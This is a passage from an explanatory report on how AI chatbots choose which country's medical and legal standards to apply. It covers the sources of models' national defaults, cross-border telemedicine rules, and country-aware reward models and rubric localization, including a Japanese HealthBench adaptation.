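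Researchers could test the explanation by attaching both the French and the American guideline to each case and asking in both languages, without saying which guideline to use. If the models still chose the American option when asked in French, the reason couldn't be that they didn't know the French guideline.

### Where the defaults come from

A model's default may come from any of three sources: the text it learned from, the feedback it received afterwards, and instructions the provider adds without showing users. None of the three studies isolates the effect of feedback.

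Hidden instructions can't fully explain the results. Wang and Suresh ran three of their seven models on their own computers, where no provider could add instructions, and found the same effect of language in all seven. Bazerbachi and colleagues also ran MedGemma themselves, and its answers still favored American guidelines. But a provider's settings could strengthen or weaken the default in a commercial chatbot.

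Training text is a likely source of these assumptions because models learn which words tend to occur together. English pages about income tax often mention the Internal Revenue Service, and Chinese pages often mention Chinese agencies. Only about 8% of the text used to train Llama 3, an American model, was in languages other than English. Bazerbachi and colleagues consider an imbalance in training data "almost certainly" the main cause of the preference for American guidelines, and point out that models from three continents share that preference. *DiSCo* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about cultural preferences from six models, which chose British or American options about 35% of the time when choosing among twelve cultures.

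But models from different countries could also share a default because their developers bought similar feedback. Bazerbachi and colleagues suggest that many raters judge answers by American rules, which would amplify the imbalance, but they didn't measure this. DeepSeek is a weaker test of the idea than Mistral, because none of the 30 cases included a Chinese guideline, while Mistral could have used French guidelines and usually didn't.

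The best evidence that *post-training*, the stage that turns a predictor of text into a chatbot, can create a national preference comes from geopolitics. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven models, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented conflict. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training and favored it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's country, although with so few models this could be chance. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that human feedback amplified cultural bias in Qwen models.

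It's unclear how far this applies to professional standards. A developer or government may care a lot about what a chatbot tells people about China and very little about which brain scan it recommends. Post-training also includes more than rater feedback. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate written answers, and Bladon and Bent didn't test the stages separately.

Text and feedback are also hard to separate because their effects multiply. As in the earlier mammogram example, feedback with a score gap of $\Delta$ multiplies the model's original odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, again with $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose the trained model tells 90% of users to start screening at 40. The odds are then 9 to 1, and at least two histories could explain them:

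| | Odds from the text | Americans among the doctors | Score gap | Final odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text caused the default | 9 to 1 | 47% | 0 | 9 to 1 |
| The feedback caused the default | 1 to 1 | 53% | 0.22 | 9 to 1 |

The final answers are the same, and the two groups of doctors are almost the same. Feedback can also reverse a default that came from the text. If the text gave odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the American answer but only 30% of the doctors were American, the trained model would give the American answer to about 2% of users.

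To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to train two copies of one model in the same way, one on American doctors' judgments and the other on, say, German doctors' judgments. They would then ask both copies questions that mention no country. If both preferred American guidelines, the feedback couldn't be the main cause. If each copy preferred the guidelines of its own raters, the feedback would be at least partly responsible. The researchers should also test the original model to see which country's guidelines it preferred before this training.

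### Rules for advice across borders

Doctors who treat patients by phone or video already need to know which country's or state's rules to follow. In the United States, the patient's location usually determines which rules apply. *Getting started with licensure*, guidance from the federal health department (HHS), explains that clinicians must meet the licensing requirements of the state where they are and have permission to practice in the state where the patient is. The North Carolina Medical Board considers medicine to take place where the patient is and can discipline doctors who don't meet the state's standard of care.

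A Texan therapist who treats a Californian by video would need permission to practice in California. If the patient threatened to kill someone, a model advising the therapist should probably start with California's *Tarasoff* decision rather than the Texan rule.

There are exceptions, many of them for patients who already have a doctor elsewhere. The AMA, the main association of American doctors, lists occasional follow-up care for established patients as one exception in a model policy for state medical boards. One state in CHOC's *Cross State Licensure Summary* lets a visitor's regular doctor at home treat her remotely. According to NACHC (2023), an association of community health centers, federal rules during the COVID-19 pandemic put certain treatments and other countermeasures under the law of the state that had licensed the practitioner.

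European law usually applies the rules of the provider's country when care is entirely remote. The European Union's *Directive 2011/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) requires cross-border care to follow the laws, standards and guidelines of the country of treatment. If a patient travels to a hospital, that is the hospital's country. For telemedicine, the directive defines it as the country where the provider is established, so a German doctor advising an Austrian patient by video follows German standards.

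The EU's Court of Justice clarified the limits of this rule in *UJ v Österreichische Zahnärztekammer* (2025). An Austrian dentist examined patients in person, while a German company planned and monitored their treatment online. The court held that the German rules covered only the remote part, so two countries' standards can apply to the same patient's treatment.

Another case concerns how far a patient's country can reject the standards of the provider's country. A German platform has patients fill in an online questionnaire and sends their answers to doctors in Ireland, who can prescribe drugs for conditions such as hair loss and erectile dysfunction. According to heise online's *Diagnosis via click*, a Munich court ruled that the platform's advertising was illegal even if the Irish doctors followed Irish rules, because German standards require a personal consultation for erectile dysfunction.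 Taylor Wessing's *Request for a preliminary ruling by Federal Court of Justice* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court whether the advertising ban is compatible with the freedom to provide services.

Licensing rules mainly determine which authority supervises the doctor. The European rule makes it easier to offer services in several countries, since the provider can follow one set of standards. But it would be a poor rule for the content of a chatbot's answers, because if Mistral applied French standards everywhere, its chatbot would tell a user in Ohio with chest pain to call the French emergency number.

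Courts use a more flexible approach, called *choice of law*, when a case has links to several jurisdictions. The relevant link depends on the issue. A dispute over who owns a house usually falls under the law of the place where the house is. In the EU, the law of the country where an injury occurred generally governs a claim for compensation. The law of the country where a consumer lives generally protects her if the seller targeted customers there. One dispute can raise several of these issues, so a court may apply different countries' laws to different parts of it.

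A chatbot could do the same by looking for the country where the user will act on the answer, which is the country of the clinic, pharmacy, tax office or court they will deal with. This is often, but not always, the country the user is currently in.

### A tourist, a migrant and a prescription

The table compares three possible rules, assuming that the chatbot's provider is French.

| User and question | Where the user is now | Provider's country | Where the user will act |
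| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 42-year-old from Leeds, on holiday in Ohio, asks about a mammogram | US | France | UK |
| The same woman has chest pain | US | France | US |
| A Hindi speaker living in San Francisco has a headache and blurred vision | US | France | US |
| The same man asks about tax on an apartment he rents out in Mumbai | US | France | India and the US |
| A German in Spain wants to fill a prescription from home | Spain | France | Spain, and Germany for reimbursement |

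The tourist will be home long before a mammogram becomes urgent, so the British program applies. The American exceptions that let doctors keep treating their established patients who are away rest on similar reasoning. If the tourist were moving to Ohio for good, the American recommendation would apply. American advice also applies to her chest pain, because it can't wait and only an American ambulance can reach her.

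For the migrant, language is the most misleading clue. In Wong's experiment, Gemini never sent the patient to an emergency room when the question was in Hindi and mentioned no location, but it did so 73% of the time when the same question placed the patient in the United States. A model still shouldn't apply American rules to everything the man asks, because his apartment is in India, and he may also have a pension there, or a marriage that an American authority needs to recognize.

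Even a user's exact location is sometimes not enough to determine which country she means. A nurse who worked in Shanghai and now lives in Berlin might ask in Chinese how to claim her pension. She could mean the Chinese pension, the German one or both.

Prescriptions show why one answer may need several countries' rules. Under the consolidated directive from the European Union (2025), a pharmacy in one member state can generally dispense a prescription from another if the drug is authorized in the pharmacy's country. The pharmacy follows its own country's rules on dispensing, including whether it may substitute an equivalent product. The directive excludes drugs that need a special medical prescription, a category that includes many narcotics. It also leaves reimbursement rules unchanged.

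A German with a prescription for the painkiller metamizole could fill it in Spain, where the drug is authorized, but not in Sweden, where it isn't. German rules would determine whether her insurer pays. An American who wanted to take the drug home would also need to check American import rules, because the FDA doesn't approve metamizole. A model that considered only the user's current location would get the drug's availability right but miss the insurance and import rules.

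### How a model could find the right country

A chatbot may receive several clues to the relevant country, and they differ in what they reveal about the user.

| Signal | How it can mislead | Cost to privacy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A country the user names | It may not be where she will act, or a saved location may be out of date | Low, since she chooses what to reveal |
| Clues in the question, such as a currency or an agency | Several countries use dollars or have a "Ministry of Health" | Low |
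| Account or billing country | People move and keep old accounts | Moderate |
| Internet address | Travel, private networks and phone roaming can all give the wrong country | Moderate, since the service receives it anyway |
| GPS | It shows where the phone is, not where the user will act | High, since it can reveal a home or a clinic |
| Language | People migrate, and many countries share a language | Low, but it may lead to guesses about ethnicity |

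A statement from the user is usually the best signal of which country's rules apply. She knows whether she is on holiday or has moved, and the model doesn't have to infer it from her phone. Such a statement also strongly affects the answers. Adding one sentence about the United States raised Wong's emergency rate by 77 points in Chinese. But in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, naming the culture also made answers more stereotyped. A doctor who specifies Japan could therefore get the model's general idea of how Japanese patients behave instead of the Japanese guideline she wants.

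Guidelines vary by country or state, so GPS is more precise than the task requires. An app could work out the country or state on the user's phone and send only that to the model. For the mammogram question, "United States" would be enough. The therapist's question depends on the state, such as "California" or "Texas", and an IP address is more likely to be wrong about the state than about the country.

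An internet address can also indicate the wrong country. A phone roaming abroad often connects through its home network, so a British tourist in Spain may appear to be in Britain. A virtual private network (VPN) routes traffic through another computer, which can make someone in Britain appear to be in Spain. These errors matter most in an emergency, when the model has little time to check where the user is and a wrong phone number could delay an ambulance.

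A user's language should count for little as evidence of their country when a better signal is available. How much it reveals also depends on who uses the service. OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially offer their chatbots in mainland China, so a person writing to them in Chinese is less likely to live there than Chinese speakers in general. A model that learned from Chinese websites to assume that people writing in Chinese live in China would be wrong more often about these users than about the people who wrote the websites.

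When there is no evidence of the user's location, Wang and Suresh recommend asking for it or stating which country the answer covers. Wong also recommends asking. Signals can also conflict, as when a woman writes "my GP", the British term for a family doctor, from a phone in Ohio. Her wording is probably the better guide if she is asking about a mammogram, but the model should use the phone's location if she has chest pain.

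## How can expert feedback be sorted and adapted by country?

When a user's question concerns Britain, the developer needs to know which answer British experts would approve, and anonymous judgments don't show that. A developer can record each expert's jurisdiction, rewrite rubrics for each country, have experts separately rate how well an answer fits their country, or link criteria to national guidelines. All of these work better with many experts in each country, but for most countries a developer will have only a few.

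### Giving the reward model the country

The most direct method is to store a jurisdiction $c$ with every comparison and give it to the reward model along with the question $x$ and the answers. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that each score now depends on the jurisdiction:

$$P(\text{expert applying } c\text{'s standard prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A,c) - r(x,B,c))}}$$

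A script can add a line such as "Jurisdiction: United Kingdom" to the question before the reward model reads it. In the earlier mammogram example, the pooled model learned a gap of 0.82 in favor of starting at 40. A model that receives the country can learn a gap of +2.94 for the United States and −2.20 for the United Kingdom. During the chatbot's training, the script fills in the country where the *user* will act. The chatbot's input must include the country too, because otherwise the chatbot can't learn to answer differently for each one.

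The country where an expert practices is easy to record but is sometimes the wrong label for their feedback. A London lawyer who judges an answer for a Kenyan client applies Kenyan law. The feedback form should therefore ask which jurisdiction's standard the expert applied and, in medicine, which guideline. It should also include an "any country" option for judgments such as whether an explanation is clear.

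Some users won't reveal their country, so the developer can prepare for them by hiding the country label in, say, a fifth of the training comparisons. The reward model will then learn the pooled gap of 0.82 for questions without a label, with all the problems of pooling. When answering those questions, the chatbot should ask for the user's country or disclose that standards differ between countries.

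A country label also captures differences unrelated to professional standards. If the British doctors on a contract happen to prefer short answers, the model will learn to give British users short answers. The developer can check for this by changing only the jurisdiction line and seeing which rankings reverse. The ranking of two starting ages should reverse, but the ranking of a long and a short explanation of the same advice should not.

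*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) argues that extra context could reverse the judgment in many, perhaps most, preference comparisons, so it proposes specifying the context first and then predicting the preference within it. It introduces datasets of "reasonable preference reversals" to test whether models can do this. A country's professional standards would be a natural context to use, but there seems to be no published test of a reward model that takes them as input.

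Old data often have no country label. If they at least show which judgments came from the same rater, a developer can try to infer the missing context. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes one way to do it:

1. A network called an encoder reads several of one rater's choices and estimates $z$, a short list of numbers that stands for the rater's hidden context.
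2. The reward model scores answers using both the text and $z$.
3. Training adjusts both networks to predict the rater's choices well without letting the estimate of $z$ drift too far from a common starting point.

In symbols, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\bigl[\ln P(\text{choices} \mid z)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid \text{choices}) \,\|\, p(z)\bigr)$$

where $q$ is the encoder's estimate, $p$ is the common starting point, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. The second term discourages the encoder from memorizing each rater's quirks.

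A British doctor's choices about blood pressure might give her a $z$ close to those of other British doctors, and the model could then predict her view on mammograms. But as with the groups in MaxMin-RLHF, $z$ isn't guaranteed to correspond to country, so the developer would have to check the inferred groups against some raters whose countries are known.

The developer also shouldn't infer $z$ from the *user's* choices. If a woman in Leeds wants to start screening at 40, her choices would resemble an American doctor's, and the chatbot would tell her to book an appointment that the NHS doesn't routinely offer. Her preferences can help the chatbot decide how to explain the rules, but they don't change which rules apply to her.

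### Rewriting rubrics for Japan

Rubrics are easier to adapt than comparisons because the local assumptions are often visible in the text. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the earlier hotline example, examined how much of HealthBench would work in Japan. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each of the 5,000 conversations together with its rubric.

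| | Conversations | Rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable directly | 4,106 (82%) | 1,956 (39%) |
| Usable after changes | 716 (14%) | 2,855 (57%) |
| Unusable | 133 (3%) | 189 (4%) |

People in different countries therefore seem to ask similar questions but need different answers. The rubric column adds up to 5,000, so the 39% is a share of whole rubrics, not of HealthBench's 48,562 individual criteria. One American hotline number could put an entire rubric in the second row. If a rubric has 11 criteria and each independently has an 8% chance of needing a change, only about 40% of rubrics will need none. A large majority of criteria could still be fine as they are.

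No physician checked the classifications, and some of the examples are debatable. Gemini rejected a criterion about using clobetasol, a strong skin steroid, without a dermatologist's supervision, because Japan sells it only on prescription. But the United States also requires a prescription, so the disagreement may be about supervision rather than a difference between the two countries' rules.

In a clearer example, a user who had just learned he had type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, and GPT-4.1 suggested lean meat, fish, tofu and natto, a Japanese dish of fermented soybeans. The answer failed a criterion that listed foods such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt.

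For the newer JHealthBench-L, Hisada and colleagues worked on far fewer conversations but had physicians check every criterion. The work had four stages:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translated HealthBench conversations and rubrics into Japanese and estimated how much each needed to change. The team used these estimates to choose 300 candidates.
2. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and drafted a local version with citations. A specialist then took 10 to 20 of the conversations and, for each criterion, kept the plain translation, accepted the draft, rewrote it or deleted it.
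3. Two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing which parts a model had written. They also graded a model's answer with the new rubric.
4. The research team, including physicians, settled the remaining disputes.

The final set has 79 conversations and 1,022 criteria. At the second stage, specialists accepted the draft for 80.7% of criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4%. The drafts may have been right less often than the low rewrite rate suggests, since a tired specialist may accept a draft that they would never have written. But reviewers at the next stage found a problem in only 5.0% of the accepted drafts, compared with 14.1% of the plain translations that specialists had kept.

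The local errors that survived until the third stage were hard to spot. Five criteria contained Japanese terms but still relied on foreign assumptions. One draft criterion named a Japanese institution but described a service that doesn't exist in Japan. A developer that searched the rubrics for foreign names would miss this kind of mistake.

GPT-5.5 also couldn't settle contradictions that were already in HealthBench, where a single rubric could combine several physicians' criteria. In a conversation about depression after childbirth, the original rubric gave 7 points for suggesting that the user split or skip a dose of her antidepressant if she felt tired, but took away 10 for recommending such a change without telling her to consult her psychiatrist. GPT-5.5 flagged the conflict, and the physicians decided to deduct 10 points for suggesting a split or skipped dose. Nobody knows whether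 the original criteria came from doctors in different countries. About a third of the problems that reviewers found in JHealthBench-L came from HealthBench itself, so part of adapting a rubric is correcting errors in the original.

Replacing only the foreign names can turn a correct criterion into a wrong one. The team briefed its physicians with a cough syrup example that isn't in the final dataset. The original conversation was in Italian, and one criterion penalized a false statement about a syrup's ingredients. Suppose, with invented details, that the criterion deducts points for saying that syrup X contains ingredient Z, which it doesn't. If a translator replaces X with the Japanese syrup Y, which does contain Z, the criterion penalizes a true statement. To preserve the criterion's purpose, the physician has to look up what Y contains and rewrite the criterion to penalize a false claim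 about those ingredients.

Experts still disagree when they use localized rubrics. Pairs of Japanese physicians who graded the same answers with the same localized criteria agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments. Their disagreement rate of about 24% is close to the 22.5% in HealthBench's international data, but the comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different cases and the Japanese physicians were reviewing the criteria while they graded. Still, country of practice can't explain most of the disagreement in the Japanese data, because all the physicians were licensed in Japan.

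### What translation alone would miss

The team also tested whether localization was worth the effort by grading 18 models with both the translated and the localized rubrics. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.424 with the translated rubrics to 0.451 with the localized ones. The model rankings were also similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.817. Tau is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 139 of the 153 pairs kept their order and 14 switched.

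Individual verdicts changed much more. In 44 cases, the conversation was the same in both versions, so the team could grade identical answers with both rubrics.

| Criteria | Verdicts that flipped |
| --- | --- |
| Text unchanged | 7.3% |
| Translated again, same content | 10.7% |
| All criteria with modified text | 17.7% |
| Adapted specifically to Japan | 25.5% |

The 7.3% is noise from running the automated grader twice. Modifying the criteria therefore added about 10 percentage points on average and about 18 for the criteria adapted to Japan.

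One of these cases, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, concerned sudden chest pain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 advised the user to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number. The answer scored 0.51 with the translated rubric, which still required a Brazilian number, and 0.84 with the localized one. Of the 54 answers, three from each of 18 models, none met the translated criterion on emergency calls, which was worth nine points, while 48 met the localized version.

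The rankings barely changed because every model lost the same nine points. A hospital that only wants to choose the best of several models could therefore use a translated rubric. Training, however, depends on the scores of individual answers. A chatbot trained on the translated rubric would earn nine points for giving a Japanese user with chest pain a Brazilian phone number, and reinforcement learning would make that answer more common.

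Localization is affordable but takes substantial time and money. The team budgeted an hour of physicians' time per conversation and paid about 860,000 yen for 80 conversations. At that rate, localizing all 5,000 HealthBench conversations would take about 5,000 hours and 54 million yen for each country. Conversations about drugs, emergency services, screening and insurance should be localized first. Rubrics also need to be kept up to date, since the Japanese versions rely on the 2025 blood pressure guideline and on vaccination rules for the 2026 financial year.

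### Rating local fit separately

A developer can also ask each expert for two scores, one for the general quality of an answer and one for how well it fits local practice. An American and a British doctor might then rate the advice to start screening at 40 like this, on an invented scale of 1 to 5:

| | American doctor | British doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, complete and supported by evidence | 4 | 4 |
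| Right under my country's standard | 5 | 1 |

The developer can pool the first row across countries and keep the second row separate by country. The doctors' shared view of the explanation then benefits users everywhere, and the British objection affects only British users.

Averaging the scores for quality and local fit would undo much of the benefit of keeping them separate. A polished answer that gets 5 for quality and 1 for local fit averages 3, the same as a plainer answer with 2 and 4. Using the lower of each answer's two scores gives 1 and 2, so the plainer answer ranks higher. Experts may also let one judgment affect the other. A British doctor annoyed by the wrong starting age might mark down the explanation as well. If quality ratings differ between countries mainly on questions where the standards differ, experts are probably mixing the two judgments.

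*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) collected separate ratings of this kind. The dataset contains 15,275 medical questions from 16 African countries. For 3,000 of the questions, 58 clinicians and 321 people without medical training rated answers from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a model or a clinician had written them. The clinicians rated correctness, possible harm, omissions and errors. The others rated whether answers to consumers' questions were relevant and helpful and reflected "African local context", but not whether they were correct.

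Clinicians used a different scale for local matters, which recorded whether an answer "requires African local expertise" rather than whether it shows that expertise. An answer about malaria treatment could require a lot of local knowledge and get it wrong. The dataset's scores for local fit therefore come from non-clinicians, who might notice that nobody nearby sells a recommended food but might not know that local guidelines call for a different drug.

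The clinicians' scale could still be very useful for assigning work. If three doctors say a question requires no local expertise, the developer can send it to any qualified expert. If they say it requires a lot, the developer can save it for someone who practices in the user's country.

"African" is also too broad a label for a professional standard. Asiedu's *AfriMed-QA* (2025), a Google Research article about the dataset, reports that more than half of the expert multiple-choice questions came from Nigeria. A Nigerian doctor may be a poor judge of what South African guidelines require. A better form would name one country and let the expert choose between "right here", "right elsewhere but not here" and "wrong everywhere". With the second option, the expert could distinguish a difference between countries' standards from a mistake while grading the answer.

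### Linking criteria to guidelines

The methods so far rely on experts to know and apply their country's standard. *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) argues that HealthBench relies too heavily on expert opinion, which can turn regional habits and personal quirks into scoring rules. The paper proposes basing rewards on version-controlled clinical guidelines.

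Each criterion would include the country, issuing body, version and date of the guideline that supports it. When the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered its starting age for mammograms in 2024, a script could have listed every criterion based on the old recommendation. The country label would also let a developer select the British or Kenyan criteria without asking the experts again.

The proposal would also give more weight to criteria with stronger evidence, using ratings such as GRADE's. Its "contextual override logic" would presumably let local circumstances take precedence when a guideline doesn't fit them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a review of evaluation projects, reports that Mutisya and colleagues drew on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines but ran no evaluation.

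*GAPS*, an alternative to HealthBench, already generates its rubrics from guidelines automatically. But GAPS only tests chatbots, so it doesn't show how well they would learn from rewards based on guidelines.

Developers should use evidence ratings only for claims about what a treatment does. Local rules, such as calling 119 for an ambulance in Japan, are not tested in randomized trials, so a system that gave untested claims little weight would wrongly discount them. For phone numbers, drug availability and legal duties, developers should check whether the rule is current and who issued it.

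In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) examined HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI benchmark based on conversations that medical professionals had with a chatbot. It has 1,135 criteria, of which 150 concern non-clinical matters such as formatting. The researchers used a language model to compare the other 985 with guidelines and similar authoritative documents, and checked the results by hand.

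| Compared with the guideline, the criterion | Criteria | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has direct support | 881 | 89% |
| Isn't covered | 67 | 7% |
| Is contradicted | 28 | 3% |
| Concerns something the guideline calls unsettled | 9 | 1% |

(Allowing for errors in the classification, Kaul and Khurshid claim only that 86% have support.)

For most criteria, anchoring would therefore add a source without changing the content. But the count doesn't show which country's guideline supports each criterion. "Start screening at 40" has direct support from the American Task Force but contradicts the NHS program. Comparing each criterion with several countries' guidelines would probably reveal more than the 28 contradictions already found. A developer could repeat the comparison with, say, British and Japanese guidelines and send local experts only the criteria whose status changed.

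The 76 criteria that guidelines either omit or describe as unsettled still need an expert's judgment. The 28 that contradict a guideline do too, because the physician may have made a mistake, followed another country's guideline or known about newer evidence. Automatic anchoring would overrule the physician in all three cases.

Kaul and Khurshid themselves oppose taking guidelines as the truth about treatment. In one of their examples, an 87-year-old woman with a weak heart had swollen feet. OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot that relies on guidelines, recommended increasing her furosemide to remove the fluid. Her physician realized that another of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, so he or she stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, which had been worsening her low potassium. A rubric based only on guideline adherence could have favored the chatbot's plan.

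Guidelines also go out of date and conflict with each other. In another of Kaul and Khurshid's examples, OpenEvidence relied on an American cholesterol guideline from 2018 and largely ignored the patient's apoB, a blood test that reflects the number of particles that can clog arteries. A Canadian guideline from 2021 gives apoB a main role alongside the traditional measure. An American cardiologist who rewarded an answer for discussing apoB might seem to be applying Canadian standards when she was following newer research.

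A developer that anchors its rewards to guidelines needs a rule for choosing between them. For British patients, for example, it could look first for a NICE guideline, then for one from a British medical society, then for one from a European society. Where a country has no guideline, local doctors could choose a foreign one to adapt, as the Philippine panel did. Experts should also be able to override a criterion if they record why. If several experts in one country keep overriding the same criterion, the developer has probably chosen the wrong guideline or an old version.

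### When a country has only a few experts

HealthBench has about four physicians per country, which is too few to train a separate reward model for each country, but ignoring country brings back the problems of pooling. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that combines each country's own ratings with the worldwide average to produce its estimate.

Suppose eight Kenyan doctors rate an answer and only two approve of it, an average of 0.25. Worldwide, 70% of doctors approve. With $n$ local ratings, the partially pooled estimate is

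$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n}{n+k} \times \text{local average} + \frac{k}{n+k} \times \text{global average}$$

The number $k$ has the same effect as adding $k$ imaginary Kenyan doctors whose votes match the worldwide average. If $k = 12$, the local weight is 8/(8+12), or 40%, and the estimate is $0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.6 \times 0.70 = 0.52$. If $k = 1$, the local weight is 8/(8+1), or 89%, and the estimate is 0.30. Depending on $k$, the same eight ratings can make the answer look narrowly acceptable or clearly bad in Kenya.

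The right $k$ depends on how much opinions on the question vary by country. If doctors everywhere follow the same standard, an unusual local average is probably due to chance, and $k$ should be large. If standards differ widely, the global average is a poor guide to Kenyan doctors' opinions, and $k$ should be small.

A developer can estimate $k$ from the disagreement rates introduced earlier. Same-country pairs disagree at a rate of twice the variance within countries. The gap between cross-country and same-country pairs is, on average, twice the variance *between* countries. The $k$ that minimizes the expected squared error is the ratio of the two variances, so

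$$k = \frac{\text{same-country disagreement}}{\text{cross-country disagreement} - \text{same-country disagreement}}$$

For an answer that 70% of doctors approve worldwide, the two values of $k$ correspond to these situations:

| | Countries differ little | Countries differ a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same-country pairs that disagree | 38.8% | 21% |
| Cross-country pairs that disagree | 42% | 42% |
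| $k$ | 12 | 1 |
| Weight of the eight Kenyan ratings | 40% | 89% |
| Estimated approval in Kenya | 0.52 | 0.30 |

Using one $k$ for every question would be a mistake. In the earlier test design, 15% of same-country pairs and 25% of cross-country pairs disagreed on average, which gives $k = 1.5$ and an estimate of 0.32. But that average could come entirely from one disputed question in seven. On the disputed question, 15% of same-country pairs and 85% of cross-country pairs disagree, so $k$ is about 0.2 and the estimate should be 0.26. On the other six, the local ratings should get no extra weight and the estimate should stay at 0.70.

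Small groups often produce misleading results by chance. If Kenyan doctors have the same 70% approval rate as everyone else, the chance that two or fewer out of eight approve is about 1.1%. Among 1,000 such questions, about 11 would seem to show a strong Kenyan objection. A developer that localized its answers to all 11 would give Kenyan users worse answers.

A single question will rarely have enough data to estimate $k$, so the developer should group similar questions. Questions about emergency numbers and screening ages would get a small $k$, while questions about how to clean a wound would get a large one. The clinicians' ratings of how much local expertise a question requires could help with the grouping.

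The same idea works inside a reward model. The developer can split the score into a part shared by all countries and a local correction:

$$r(x, A, c) = g(x, A) + d(x, A, c)$$

Training then penalizes large corrections $d$, more strongly for topics on which countries agree. The score stays close to the shared part when there is little local data and moves away from it as local experts add judgments.

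The average rating from countries that share a guideline is sometimes a better starting point than the worldwide average. If Kenya and Uganda follow the same World Health Organization guideline on malaria, Ugandan doctors' ratings will usually be more informative about Kenya than American doctors' ratings. The developer can then use Kenyan doctors' ratings to adjust the group's average.

Partial pooling should be used for approval rates and scores, but not for rules such as blood pressure thresholds, because an average may match no guideline. It also works poorly for law. Suppose 200 Californian lawyers say that a therapist has a duty to protect a threatened person, and one Texan lawyer says that Texas recognizes no duty to warn. The Californians' answers are not evidence about Texas law, however many there are. The developer should read the Texas case, *Thapar*, and perhaps consult a second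 Texan lawyer.

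## How well do models follow a local standard once it is named?

Telling a model which country a question is about doesn't ensure that it applies that country's rules. Models still do better on American medicine than on medicine elsewhere, and some attribute correct legal rules to the wrong countries. Supplying the text of the local guideline helps far more than a web search. Two large studies in Kenya tested a locally adapted AI system on real patients, but neither shows how much the local adaptation contributed.

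### American and international guidance

The Google study that found an 11-point gap between American and international cases, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, named the patient's country in every question. It drew on BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that doctors use to look up diagnosis and treatment. For some conditions the publisher has both an American and an International edition, and the researchers used 82 such pairs. They built the test in four steps:

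1. A Gemini model compared the two editions and listed differences that would change what a doctor does, such as another first-choice drug or a lower threshold. It ignored spelling, units and drug names.
2. An automated check discarded differences that were not real or not clinically important.
3. The model invented a patient for whom the difference is decisive, and wrote down what a good plan contains under each edition.
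4. Seven Gemini models wrote plans for the patient in each location. An automated grader scored every plan from 1 to 4, and only a 4 counted as following the guideline.

This produced 731 pairs of cases. In one, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes but a low ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke (4.5% by the British calculator). The American edition recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. The International edition follows NICE, which routinely offers one only when that risk is at least 10%. A plan that starts her on a statin is therefore right in the United States but wrong in Britain.

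| Average share of plans that followed the guideline | American cases | International cases | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient and country only | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 points |
| With web search | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 points |
| With the matching guideline attached | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 points |

(The study reports the last row and the changes from the first row, from which the other percentages follow.)

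Web search raised the International score by only 4.2 points, compared with 18.9 for the guideline. It narrowed the gap between the American and International scores almost as much as the guideline did, but partly because the American score fell slightly. The models searched only once per case, and the results could include American or old pages.

Attaching the guideline also raised the American score by 13 points, so the models had trouble with details in American cases too. Even with the right text attached, they failed 23% of the International cases. A full guideline covers many kinds of patient, and the model has to find the one rule that applies. On the study's 3,200 ordinary American cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guideline 92.4% of the time when it had the whole text and 96.2% when it had only the relevant section. The regional test didn't include this shorter format, which would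 probably help there too.

Every model scored lower when given the wrong region's guideline than when given none. This is partly good news, because it shows that the models follow the text they receive. But a chatbot that looks up guidelines automatically can do harm by picking the wrong country's. For example, a woman in Leeds would be worse off if the chatbot used the American guideline than if it used none.

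Some of the wrong answers included British details but applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. They mentioned NHS services, advised calling 999, or named Hartmann's solution, which Americans call lactated Ringer's. For the woman with diabetes, such an answer might recommend seeing her GP to start a statin. Words like "GP" are far more common on British websites than the 10% threshold is, so a model probably learns the vocabulary more easily than the rule.

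A British patient is unlikely to notice this mistake, because everything she can check herself is correct. The Japanese physicians who localized HealthBench found a similar problem in rubrics that used Japanese terms but relied on foreign assumptions. A developer testing whether a model follows a local standard should therefore score the threshold, drug or dose, and give no credit for local vocabulary.

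The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. The automated grader gave the same score as a physician on 178 of 200 plans, but all 200 were for American cases. Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, so errors common to those models could go undetected. The study tested only Google's smaller Flash and Flash Lite models.

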